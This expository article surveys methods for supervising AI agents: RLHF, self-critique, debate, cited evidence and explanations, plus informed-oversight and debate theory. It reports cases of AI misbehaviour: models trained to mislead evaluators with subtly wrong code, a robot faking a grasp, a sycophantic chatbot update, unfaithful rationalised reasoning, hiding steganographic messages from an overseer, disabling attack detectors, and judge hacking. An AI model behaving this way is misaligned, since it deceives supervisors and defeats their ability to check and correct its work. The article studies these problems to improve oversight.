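# Self-critique, debate and explanation as aids to supervising AI agents, and the problem of rationalisation

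## What a supervised agent is asked to explain

Self-critique, debate and explanation are methods for supervising AI agents whose work a person could not check unaided. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files and running other software, and then returns a result. It is now usually built around a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text. The supervisor is a person, or a system acting for that person, who evaluates the agent's work and thereby rewards or corrects the agent. Under all these methods, the agent provides more than a result. It may list the weaknesses of its answer, argue for the opposite answer, cite evidence or describe its reasoning. But the supervisor evaluates this extra material too, so training can teach an agent to write explanations that satisfy a supervisor without teaching it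 to report what produced the answer.

Suppose an online shop's checkout page takes four seconds to load. A manager who cannot read code asks an agent to fix this, and mentions having heard that "storing things" makes websites faster. The agent recommends changing the software to calculate each price once an hour and store it, instead of calculating every price afresh for each visitor. The manager tries the new version and the page loads at once. Nothing on the screen shows that, after the shop changes a price, customers will go on paying the old one for up to an hour. The manager has to approve or reject the change, and on this evidence would surely approve it.

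### How an evaluation becomes a reward

Developers train language models partly on verdicts like the manager's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this technique, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences, often by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they generate many responses with the first model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They use a reward model because people are too slow to provide all the scores that training needs.

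In its usual form, the reward model learns by making this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, the two $y$ terms are the responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. It does not depend on whether the preferred response was right. If the manager prefers the stored prices to a slower remedy that always charges the correct amount, the reward model learns to score the stored prices higher.

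OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early example of the consequences. It describes simulated robots that learned from a person who repeatedly picked the better of two video clips. About 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, were enough to teach one robot a backflip. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluator judge depth. This gave the evaluator better information without changing the training method, and the methods in this field follow the same strategy.

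Lambert calls the general problem over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls and then falls. One of his examples is a model that learns to write long, confident-sounding responses that score well and help nobody. Developers limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point, but Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned imitation of human preference. RLHF is now only one part of how companies train models after the initial stage. Where a computer can check an answer, as with a sum or a program that has tests, developers also reward the model for passing the check. This takes human judgement out of the scoring, but if the check covers only part of the job, a model can still score well without doing the rest.

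Widely used products have had this problem too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company thought that several changes had combined to cause the shift, so this reward was probably one cause among several. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

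*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the manager's problem. Students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers checked the programs against a much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the students' tests, and programs that were harder to read.

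The researchers rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward after observing that evaluators used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which answers the objection that they had set the model up to do this. Its results also matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students' verdicts matched one another. The effect also appeared on a reading task, where the reward came from a large public collection of human preferences and the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems. The mechanism does not depend on model size, however, and supervisors who cannot read code may be easier to mislead than Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who could.

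### Four things the agent can add

A *critique* is a statement of what is wrong with an answer, and a *self-critique* is one that a model writes about its own answer. For example, the agent at the shop might write that stored prices can be an hour out of date. The manager cannot judge the code, but can judge how much this flaw matters to the business by considering how often prices change and what happens if a customer pays an outdated price. This helps only if the agent names the flaw that matters. A manager who rewards candour would also reward a self-critique that admits only to some untidy file names, because it would look just as candid.

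The agent, or a second copy of it, can also argue for the opposite answer. In a *debate*, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and each earns reward for convincing a *judge*, a human or weaker AI model that decides between them. One debater would urge the manager to accept the change, and the other would urge rejection and have a strong incentive to bring up the old prices. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) expresses the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* explains the original motive in lay terms. The logic behind an AI system's action, say in defending a network against hackers, may be too complex for a person to follow, but the person might still follow an argument about it.

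Researchers usually test whether the opposition helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the wrong answer half the time and let it write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge received the same amount of argument in both settings. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one persuasive expert faces one uninformed evaluator. The manager who hears only from the agent is in the position of a consultancy judge, except that nobody has told the agent to defend a wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of debate itself, *judge hacking*, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's biases and errors instead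 of by being right.

Cited evidence is the third kind of help. The agent could attach the loading times before and after the change, and the passage in the shop's own documentation that says when prices update. The manager can then check something without trusting the agent's prose. Michael and colleagues built a strict version of this, in which judges answered questions about a story they could not read and debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as word-for-word. A round of debate could expose at most about 1.8% of an average story. The marking proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that the debater left out nothing important. Selection matters because Wen and colleagues found that trained models defended wrong answers on the reading task with cherry-picked and sometimes invented evidence. In the shop example, accurate loading times would not alert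 the manager to the old prices.

Last, the agent can explain its reasoning, which it may do in two texts that are easily confused. Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, while they work towards an answer. They may then write a separate, much shorter explanation for the user, which can disagree with the trace. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) asks an AI grader to look for such disagreements, and gives it the example of a model that guesses in its trace and then presents the answer as the result of careful reasoning. The shop's manager could learn from the trace whether the agent had ever considered price changes, provided that the manager could get through it (a trace can be very long) and could trust it.

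### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its reader and *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws nearly the same distinction and points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Its example is a system with a separate component that writes the explanations, trained on explanations that people wrote. Such a component learns what explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the decisions they are meant to explain.

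A language model can give a correct explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) uses the example of 2x + 5 = 15, which a model readily solves and explains: subtract 5 from both sides, halve what is left, and x is 5. This explanation is plausible and correct, but a model that had seen the equation many times in training and simply recalled the answer could produce the same one. Quoting an earlier definition by the researcher Camburu, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model produced its answer, with a sound argument for that answer.

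A manager who will rely on the agent again needs to know what led it to recommend a change, even if the reasons it gives are true and sufficient. For a single decision, such reasons can be enough, which is roughly why a debate can be useful even when neither debater reports its own motives, since the judge weighs the arguments on their merits. But suppose the agent recommended stored prices because the manager had mentioned storing things. An explanation that covers only loading times hides this, and the next time the manager mentions a bad idea, the agent will recommend that too, with reasons that read just as well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a more serious case, in which a judge in court sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the program's real reasoning. It argues that an explanation that is plausible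 but unfaithful may be the worst case in that setting.

Reward pushes explanations towards plausibility because a supervisor can see whether an explanation is plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) suggests treating plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, and lists persuasion among the ordinary reasons people explain themselves. Faithfulness is much harder to reward because a supervisor can't judge it from the explanation alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. A trace that reads like a derivation still affects the reader, and *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that the appearance of rationality can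 raise trust without justifying it.

### Reasons that come after the answer

An explanation can fall short of the real process in two ways that people tend to confuse. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use the term *post-hoc reasoning* for cases in which the model has settled its answer before it writes the trace. That term concerns timing, whereas *rationalisation* is a justification that the agent presents as the reason for its answer but that leaves out or misstates what produced the answer.

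The shop's agent could settle on an answer before working out its reasons and still not rationalise. It might recognise a slow checkout page at once as a familiar problem, apply the usual remedy, and then write, "This is the standard fix for pages of this kind. I checked it afterwards, and these are the loading times." This correctly tells the manager that the answer came before the reasons. The agent would be rationalising if it wrote that it had compared three remedies and chosen the fastest, when it had compared nothing and followed the manager's hint. Both explanations might give the same loading times. A model can also rationalise without settling on its answer early, by reasoning at length under the influence of the hint and never mentioning it.

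Cox and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning may be useful when the model's early answer is right, but it causes problems when that answer is wrong. They pushed models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activity, then read the traces. Some traces contained an invented premise that supported the answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them. A careful reader might catch a faulty inference, but catching an invented premise requires knowing the facts, and the manager does not know the facts about the code.

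Some evidence suggests that early answers and misreported causes are distinct in practice as well as in definition. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models began with a strong belief about a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more likely when the initial belief was weak. If this pattern holds generally, a test that detects early answers will not work as a test for misreported causes.

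People and agents can give false accounts of their reasons without lying. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people asked why they preferred one item to another gave reasons that had played no part in the choice. Patients with certain brain injuries do this more dramatically, and believe what they say. Language models may do something structurally similar, producing the text that an explanation would probably contain without any access to the causes it describes. So finding that an agent rationalises does not by itself show that it intends to deceive, though its manager is misinformed either way.

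### Three questions for the evidence

Several kinds of research can help show whether these aids improve a supervisor's judgement. Theoretical work can identify the conditions under which honest argument ought to win. Researchers can also give judges questions with known answers and compare how often they are right with and without help. Training experiments show whether models can learn to criticise work usefully, and audits of citations show whether the evidence an agent offers supports its claims.

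To test whether explanations give the real causes of a model's answers, researchers change one thing in the request, such as the manager's hint, and check whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. They also measure or alter the model's internal activity, as Cox and colleagues did.

Whether anyone can read a complete trace depends on *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict some property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The most direct evidence comes from reports on deployed systems, which show how much text agents produce, who or what reads it, and what the readers miss.

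## Theory: rewarding an explanation

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. An agent, A, produces an output, y. A supervisor, B (an "overseer" in this literature), scores y, and training makes A more likely to produce outputs that score well. Even if B is more capable than A, as Christiano allowed, A may know something about y that B doesn't. If what B is missing makes y worse, B will score y too high. The manager of the online shop has a harder version of this problem because the agent is also the better programmer.

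In Christiano's example, B asks for an original piece of writing and A plagiarises one. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues develop the example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where B asks for a novel. A rewords a published book by some simple scheme, so that a text search finds nothing, although anyone who compared the two books side by side would see the copying at once. Copying is easier than detecting it, because A needs to know only one book and B has to find that book among all the others, so greater intelligence doesn't help B much. B could check which books A opened while writing, but that wouldn't reveal a book A had memorised during training.

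A more formal version comes from jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki article. Let U(y) be what y is really worth and B(y) the score that B gives it. Rewarding A with B(y) works if A cannot predict whether B's score is too high or too low. In that case the output with the highest expected score is also the one with the highest expected worth, given everything that A knows:

$$\arg\max_y \mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \arg\max_y \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

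Plagiarism breaks this condition because A knows that B's score for the copied essay is too high. The scheme would fail even if B's scores were right on average over all possible essays, because training steers A towards the essays that B overrates.

### What A could prove to B

One remedy is to ask A what it knows. How much this helps depends on what A can prove. In one of jessicat's examples, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid that has many solutions, and its entries are good only if the rest of the grid can be completed. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions disagree with A's entries, so B can't tell whether those entries are good. A can prove that they are by showing its completed grid.

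Taylor and colleagues' second example is much harder to solve. A has to draw pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages in them, which is called steganography. A could hide a message to a third party, C, in the last binary digit of each colour value, where nobody would see the difference. In a picture with no message, those digits would be random. But if A encrypts its message with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only C can decrypt, the encrypted digits look random too. However intelligent B is, it cannot tell which pictures contain messages, so, as jessicat points out, it has to give them all the same score.

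A could prove its own guilt by handing over the message and letting B repeat the scrambling, but it has no comparably short proof of innocence. B could require A to generate its random digits by a procedure B can verify, but jessicat doubts that this would work for problems that differ much from this one. A reader commented on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the same article, that it is easy to get an agent to reveal a proof that its work is good, since the proof raises its score. If the only available proof is that the work is bad, B needs a way to get the agent to make the case against itself. Realistic tasks will usually have arguments on both sides.

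### Paying for information

Christiano's suggestion was that A should output a report, z, along with y. For the plagiarised novel, the report could list the works that A had copied from or alluded to. Taylor and colleagues want such a report to be as informative as possible even when it costs the novel its high score. If A's only reward is B's score for y after reading z, A will leave out whatever would lower the score. The natural correction is to pay A for informative reports as well:

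$$R = B + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}$$

Here B is the supervisor's score for the output given the report, Info measures how much the supervisor learned from the report that they could not have worked out alone, and λ sets the weight of Info relative to B.

The numbers in this example are invented. A can write an honest essay of middling quality, which B scores at 0.6, and A then has nothing to disclose. Or A can copy a very good essay, which B scores at 0.9 if A keeps quiet and at 0.1 if A admits to the copying. The admission counts as one unit of information.

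| What A does | Score (B) | Info | Reward | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plagiarises and conceals it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plagiarises and discloses it | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + λ | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Below λ = 0.8, A does best by plagiarising and concealing it. Above 0.8, A does best by plagiarising and admitting it, which still gives B a worthless essay. Writing an original essay is never the best option, because concealed plagiarism earns 0.9 whatever the value of λ. Saunders describes both failures in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The agent either chooses actions because they can be explained well, or chooses actions that look good and withholds the explanation. The comment on Arbital mentions the first failure, in which A chooses whatever gives it the most to report.

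If B also rewarded A for truthfully reporting that it has nothing to disclose, the rewards for the original essay and for hidden plagiarism would rise by the same amount. A plagiarist who hides the copying can submit the same report, and B cannot tell the two apart.

### Scoring the essay and the report separately

The problem in the example arises because B adds the two rewards together, which lets A trade one against the other. Suppose instead that B rewards the report z only for being informative about whatever essay A has written, and rewards the essay y only for its score after the report. If the essay is plagiarised, the reward for the report is now 1 for disclosing and 0 for concealing, and the damage to the essay's score doesn't count against it, so A discloses. The essay then scores 0.1 if A copies and 0.6 if A writes its own, so A writes its own. Taylor and colleagues describe the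 same two goals, an action that scores well given the reporting arrangement and a report that is informative given the action.

This works only if B can recognise a fact that A might have withheld, once A states it. That is a reasonable assumption for plagiarism, since B can open the named book and compare. The shop's manager could follow a warning about old prices, but perhaps not one about a flaw that only a programmer would see. B must also be able to reject false confessions, since otherwise A could earn the reward for information by inventing sources.

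Christiano doubted that anyone could implement the separation, and it is much easier to describe than to build. The same model writes the essay and the report, so training on the essay's score also changes the parts of the model that the report depends on. One way to raise that score is to produce flaws that the report-writing part of the model cannot put into words. Taylor and colleagues leave open how to train a system on both goals. Researchers later tried to do this by rewarding a model's confessions separately from its answers.

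They also raise a difficulty with the form of the report. A list of borrowed works would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages. If A can commit another offence that B has never thought of, B doesn't know what to ask for. A completely open-ended report avoids this, but then B needs a general way to measure how informative it is.

Saunders tries to keep the summed reward and change the information B has when scoring. B scores each essay before reading its report but after reading every earlier report, and rewards only new information. With the same invented numbers, plagiarism with disclosure earns 0.9 + λ the first time. After that B can recognise the trick, so the score drops to 0.1, the bonus disappears, and the original essay earns more, at 0.6. A gains nothing by saving tricks for later, because training treats each essay as a separate episode. For this to work, the report has to teach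 B about a whole class of essays. If A names only the book it copied, it can copy a different one next time, so it has to explain its rewording scheme for B to look for the scheme in later essays.

One drawback is that B rewards a bad essay whenever A finds a new trick. Saunders himself points out that A gets a reward only once for each kind of explanation, which makes explaining harder to learn. He adds that A may be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it well enough for B to understand it, and that some deceptions may have no explanation that generalises.

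Saunders's other proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not use the report. B checks a few books at random and makes the penalty for plagiarism larger the less likely B was to find it, a principle Saunders takes from Jeremy Bentham. To use invented numbers again, if B can compare the essay with one book out of a library of 10,000, a penalty of 9,000 points is enough to make the expected reward for copying negative. B still has to recognise the copying when it compares the essay with the right book. A also has to understand the penalty correctly, which is difficult for an agent that learns from experience and might never incur it. An agent that does understand it may become too cautious. Saunders imagines A writing about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, to avoid accidentally resembling one of the many books on Shakespeare.

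### Why not demand everything?

B could instead demand a full account of how A produced the essay. If A copied, the account would include the copying somewhere. jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes but objects that B would have to understand how A's mind works, which is a strong requirement for a method meant to suit any agent.

Christiano rejected the demand as well. A system more sophisticated than its user may be unable to describe its reasoning fully, much as an expert struggles to explain a judgement to a layperson. B also doesn't need to understand everything A does, only to know the facts A knows that bear on whether y is good. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is far easier than choosing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably doesn't "know" anything that its user doesn't.

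Under this narrower requirement, B must still find out which facts those are. If a fact is stored in the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and never appears in a trace, B can't discover it by reading.

### Explanations chosen to persuade

In an earlier post on Arbital, *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano had instead assumed that A optimises for plausibility, and asked what else would have to hold for the supervisor to still reach the right answer. He considered calling an action good to the extent that he would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems would write these explanations and be trained to make them as compelling as possible, so the proposal would not rely on the systems being honest or wanting to help.

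Christiano concluded that the explanations would have to be very rich. They would have to teach the listener any unfamiliar concepts and cover the alternatives to an option and the evidence against a conclusion. Otherwise, the most compelling case for a bad action might persuade the listener more than the most compelling case for a good one. For example, if a case for stored prices left out the slower remedy, the shop's manager would have nothing to compare them with. To make this easier, Christiano allowed different parts of an explanation to serve different goals. The simplest arrangement he mentions rewards a second expert for arguing against the first one's recommendation, which is close to debate.

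Language models could not yet explain themselves well enough for such a test, so Christiano proposed testing people first. In his proposal, a user with little time and little knowledge of the field gets advice from experts who care about neither the user nor the truth. For example, finance professionals might advise a consumer on choosing investments, or physicists might advise an undergraduate on predicting the result of a new experiment. The user controls only what the experts are rewarded for. The arrangement succeeds if the user decides nearly as well as the experts would have decided for the user if they had cared. He thought that sessions of two to eight hours, with the experts playing for pretend money and trying in good faith to win, would already be informative.

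Even a successful experiment with people would leave much unresolved. Human experts may follow the norms of polite discussion even when the incentives favour lying, or may be bad at lying. Christiano worried more that AI systems would think in unfamiliar ways than that they would be too far ahead of their users. Such an experiment also tests whether listeners can evaluate explanations, not whether an AI system can explain what it is doing, which it might fail to do even with a perfect listener.

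### Rejecting what the supervisor cannot understand

In an online exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a much simpler approach to Christiano, in which B gives a low score to any action whose reason it can't understand. A would then learn to propose actions that B understands. This might limit A to what B could have thought of, but Christiano planned at the time to make supervisors steadily more capable, so Dai expected the limit to rise with them.

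Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that a supervisor who follows Dai's rule must forgo them. A more capable supervisor would eventually understand those actions, but by then the agent would have found others that were even harder to understand. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the example of an AI system that recommends a particle accelerator design based on physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of useful things that the system could do.

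Dai asked why B couldn't just observe that such actions turn out well. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because A may know why the results only look good. Suppose B wants protection from hackers and rewards A whenever there is no sign of an attack. A can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed one.

He also questioned whether the rule was well defined. Every action has some consequences that B understands and many that B doesn't, so actions don't divide neatly into understood and not understood. This seems the stronger objection. The shop's manager would have said, sincerely, that the change made sense because storing a price is quicker than calculating it. A rule against approving what one doesn't understand doesn't protect a person who is unaware of not understanding it.

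Dai then suggested that B should imagine having come up with the action and ask how much approval it would deserve. People make mistakes about their own ideas too, so it is not obvious that the agent's ideas are any riskier. Christiano thought that people who work out a sophisticated plan generally know why it works, whereas a powerful search for high-scoring plans can find one that scores well for some other reason. Dai was not fully persuaded and gave a good counterexample. A person with a faulty attack detector might try various defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it because it seemed to work. So people can make the same mistake without an agent, at least when they judge by results, but an agent in training gets many more attempts at finding such a defence.

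Dai also proposed a fallback, in which A gives its rationale to B as a hint. Christiano saw two problems with this. B sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and A has no incentive to offer one without something like debate. A may also have learned complicated regularities from its training data that no hint could convey.

Another participant imagined an agent that searches for plans that both serve a harmful aim and look good with a normal explanation attached. Asking that agent for explanations would achieve nothing. Dai answered that further training should favour a similar agent that cared less about the harmful aim and more about B's approval, until the aim disappeared. The participant agreed in theory, but replied that training doesn't reliably find the best-scoring agent. Dai himself thought that optimising hard enough for approval would find flaws in how B judges, which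 would be judge hacking.

### What a guarantee would look like

Christiano later tried to define the supervisor that informed oversight needs. *Towards formalizing universality* starts from a set of beliefs, ours, and asks when we would trust B's beliefs over A's about everything. Write 𝔼 for our own expectations, and $\mathbb{E}_B$ and $\mathbb{E}_A$ for B's and A's. B dominates A if, for every quantity X and for any (suitably simple) information Φ about what the two of them believe,

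$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B, \mathbb{E}_A)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}_B[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_B, \mathbb{E}_A)]$$

Whatever we hear about A's opinion, our best guess is still what we expect B to think. The shop's manager fails this condition, because if we heard that the agent expected customers to pay outdated prices but that the manager did not, we would believe the agent.

The argument for oversight is simple when the supervisor passes. Suppose B scores each output by B's honest expectation of how good it is, and A always picks the output with the highest score. If A picks $y_1$ over $y_2$, then B expects $y_1$ to be better, and so do we, because we trust B over A. A has no private knowledge left that could make the choice worse for us.

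The conclusion is about what we should expect, which Christiano acknowledges is weaker than knowing that A won't succeed in tricking B. It depends on whose beliefs 𝔼 represents, so engineers and users could reach different verdicts on the same supervisor. B could also meet the definition even if we trust it for bad reasons. The argument assumes that training finds the highest-scoring output and that the agent later works under the same conditions as in training. Christiano considered several candidates for B, including debates with a human judge in which the debaters learn alongside the agent they examine. He didn't think any of the practical versions would meet the definition without some further mechanism.

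Theory is more reliable for rejecting a reward than for endorsing one. In the essay example, we can show without an experiment that if a concealed fault scores higher than honest work, no choice of λ will make honest work the best option. But the values 0.9 and 0.6 in the example are assumptions. We would need trials with actual supervisors to learn how often a concealed fault outscores honest work, and we would have to train an actual model to see whether it learns to conceal faults.

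## Theory: arguing against oneself

The simplest of Christiano's arrangements for persuasive explanations rewards a second expert for arguing against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a game that an AI model can play against a copy of itself. The paper starts with a supervisor who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Having the model criticise its own answers would help, but the supervisor might not be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one. The model would then have to criticise the criticism, and so on. A debate continues until it reaches a statement that a person can judge.

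### The rules of the game

Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains only what the other loses. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but without a definition of honesty the two could collude on a consistent false story.

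Suppose the shop's manager has to decide whether to store prices. Alice says yes, because the page loads at once. Bob says no, because the stored prices may be outdated. Alice answers that the shop changes its prices only at three in the morning, when almost nobody is buying. The debate should go on until one side has nothing left to say that could change the manager's mind. Feeling sure isn't enough, because the manager might have felt sure after any of these statements. Alice also has to answer Bob's objection. If she proposed a different remedy instead, she would lose for giving up her original answer.

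The debaters in the 2018 game choose their own answers, unlike a consultant who is assigned one, and both may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that under optimal play, when neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

One model can play both sides, much as Go programs practise against themselves. This keeps the sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute. The model also faces a better opponent as it improves. Each side could read the other's internal activity from earlier turns. This would expose a deliberate lie to the opponent, who would still have to refute it in front of the judge. After training, the developer can leave out the debate and use only the opening answer. The shop's manager might then never see an argument, and would depend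 on how well other people had judged debates during training.

### One path through a large argument

The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. The claim is plausible because a liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent has to refute only one.

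Suppose Alice claims that a large program never charges a customer twice. She divides the program into ten parts and claims that each is free of this fault. She can keep dividing each part into ten, and five rounds of division give 100,000 pieces, each short enough for a programmer to check. Assume that her original claim is true exactly when every piece is sound. At a minute per piece, a programmer would need about 1,667 hours to check them all, or roughly ten months of full-time work.

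In a debate, Bob names the one part out of ten that he says contains the fault. Alice divides that part into ten, Bob names one of those, and after five choices they reach a single piece, which the programmer, acting as judge, checks in a minute. The judge has to follow six claims, the original and one from each of the five levels. If there is a faulty piece and Bob knows where it is, he wins whatever Alice says. If there is none, every path he could choose ends at a sound piece, and he loses. In both cases the judge reaches the right verdict on the whole program after seeing one piece in 100,000.

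Irving and colleagues use counting to show that the argument can take forms other than a list of parts that must all be sound. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then puts two primes in 9 to 12 and one in 13 to 16, and Bob disputes 9 to 12. After two more halvings Alice ends up claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. For a billion numbers, about 30 halvings would be enough.

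To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that works in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If only Alice speaks, H can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a completed Sudoku. Computer scientists call this class NP. If Alice and Bob alternate, Alice can win on question q when

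$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever reply $x_1$ Bob makes, she has an answer $x_2$, and so on until H accepts her side. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves is one example. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

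Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They also describe a simple task on which their protocol fails. To check a long simulation, Bob can keep halving it, as with the primes, until the disagreement is about a single step. But if every step involves chance, Alice can choose random outcomes that each look unsuspicious and together produce a final result that would almost never happen.

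"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit for 59.4% of the images. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9%. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest debater's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%. Both debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and neither could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested how well debaters select evidence, not how well they argue in words.

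### When nobody knows where the flaw is

In the theorem, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always knows which piece is faulty. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what can go wrong when his computing power is limited. Alice can make an *obfuscated argument*, which is so large that neither she nor Bob knows where its flaw is.

Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 pieces is faulty and neither debater can find it. Bob may have good reason to doubt Alice's claim, because programs of this size usually contain such faults, but he has to name a piece. If he chooses at random, Alice wins 99,999 of every 100,000 debates on average. She would win all of them if the program were sound, so the judge learns almost nothing from her victory. If the judge instead accepted "there must be a fault somewhere" as a refutation, Bob could defeat every long argument, including the true ones.

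Self-play doesn't help, because the two sides are equally ignorant. Reading Alice's internal activity doesn't help either, because it doesn't contain the location of the fault. Informed oversight also fails, since Alice has nothing to disclose. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed sub-claim may take far more computation than producing the sub-claims, which would make lying easier than refuting a lie.

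### Pointing to a single step

One way to restrict Alice is *cross-examination*. She writes down every step of her computation, Bob points to one that doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the judge checks only that step. Because Alice has committed to all the steps, she cannot change her account of one part when Bob attacks another.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this method to work out how little a judge has to read. They define *Debate Query Complexity*, or DQC, as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly. They treat the computation as a network of simple units called gates, most of which combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's value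 for the gate, and the values of its two inputs. For a question $f$ that a network of $s$ gates can answer, this gives

$$DQC(f) \leq \log_2(s) + 3$$

For a network with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the network's size adds one more bit. In the program example, Bob needs 17 bits to name one of the 100,000 pieces.

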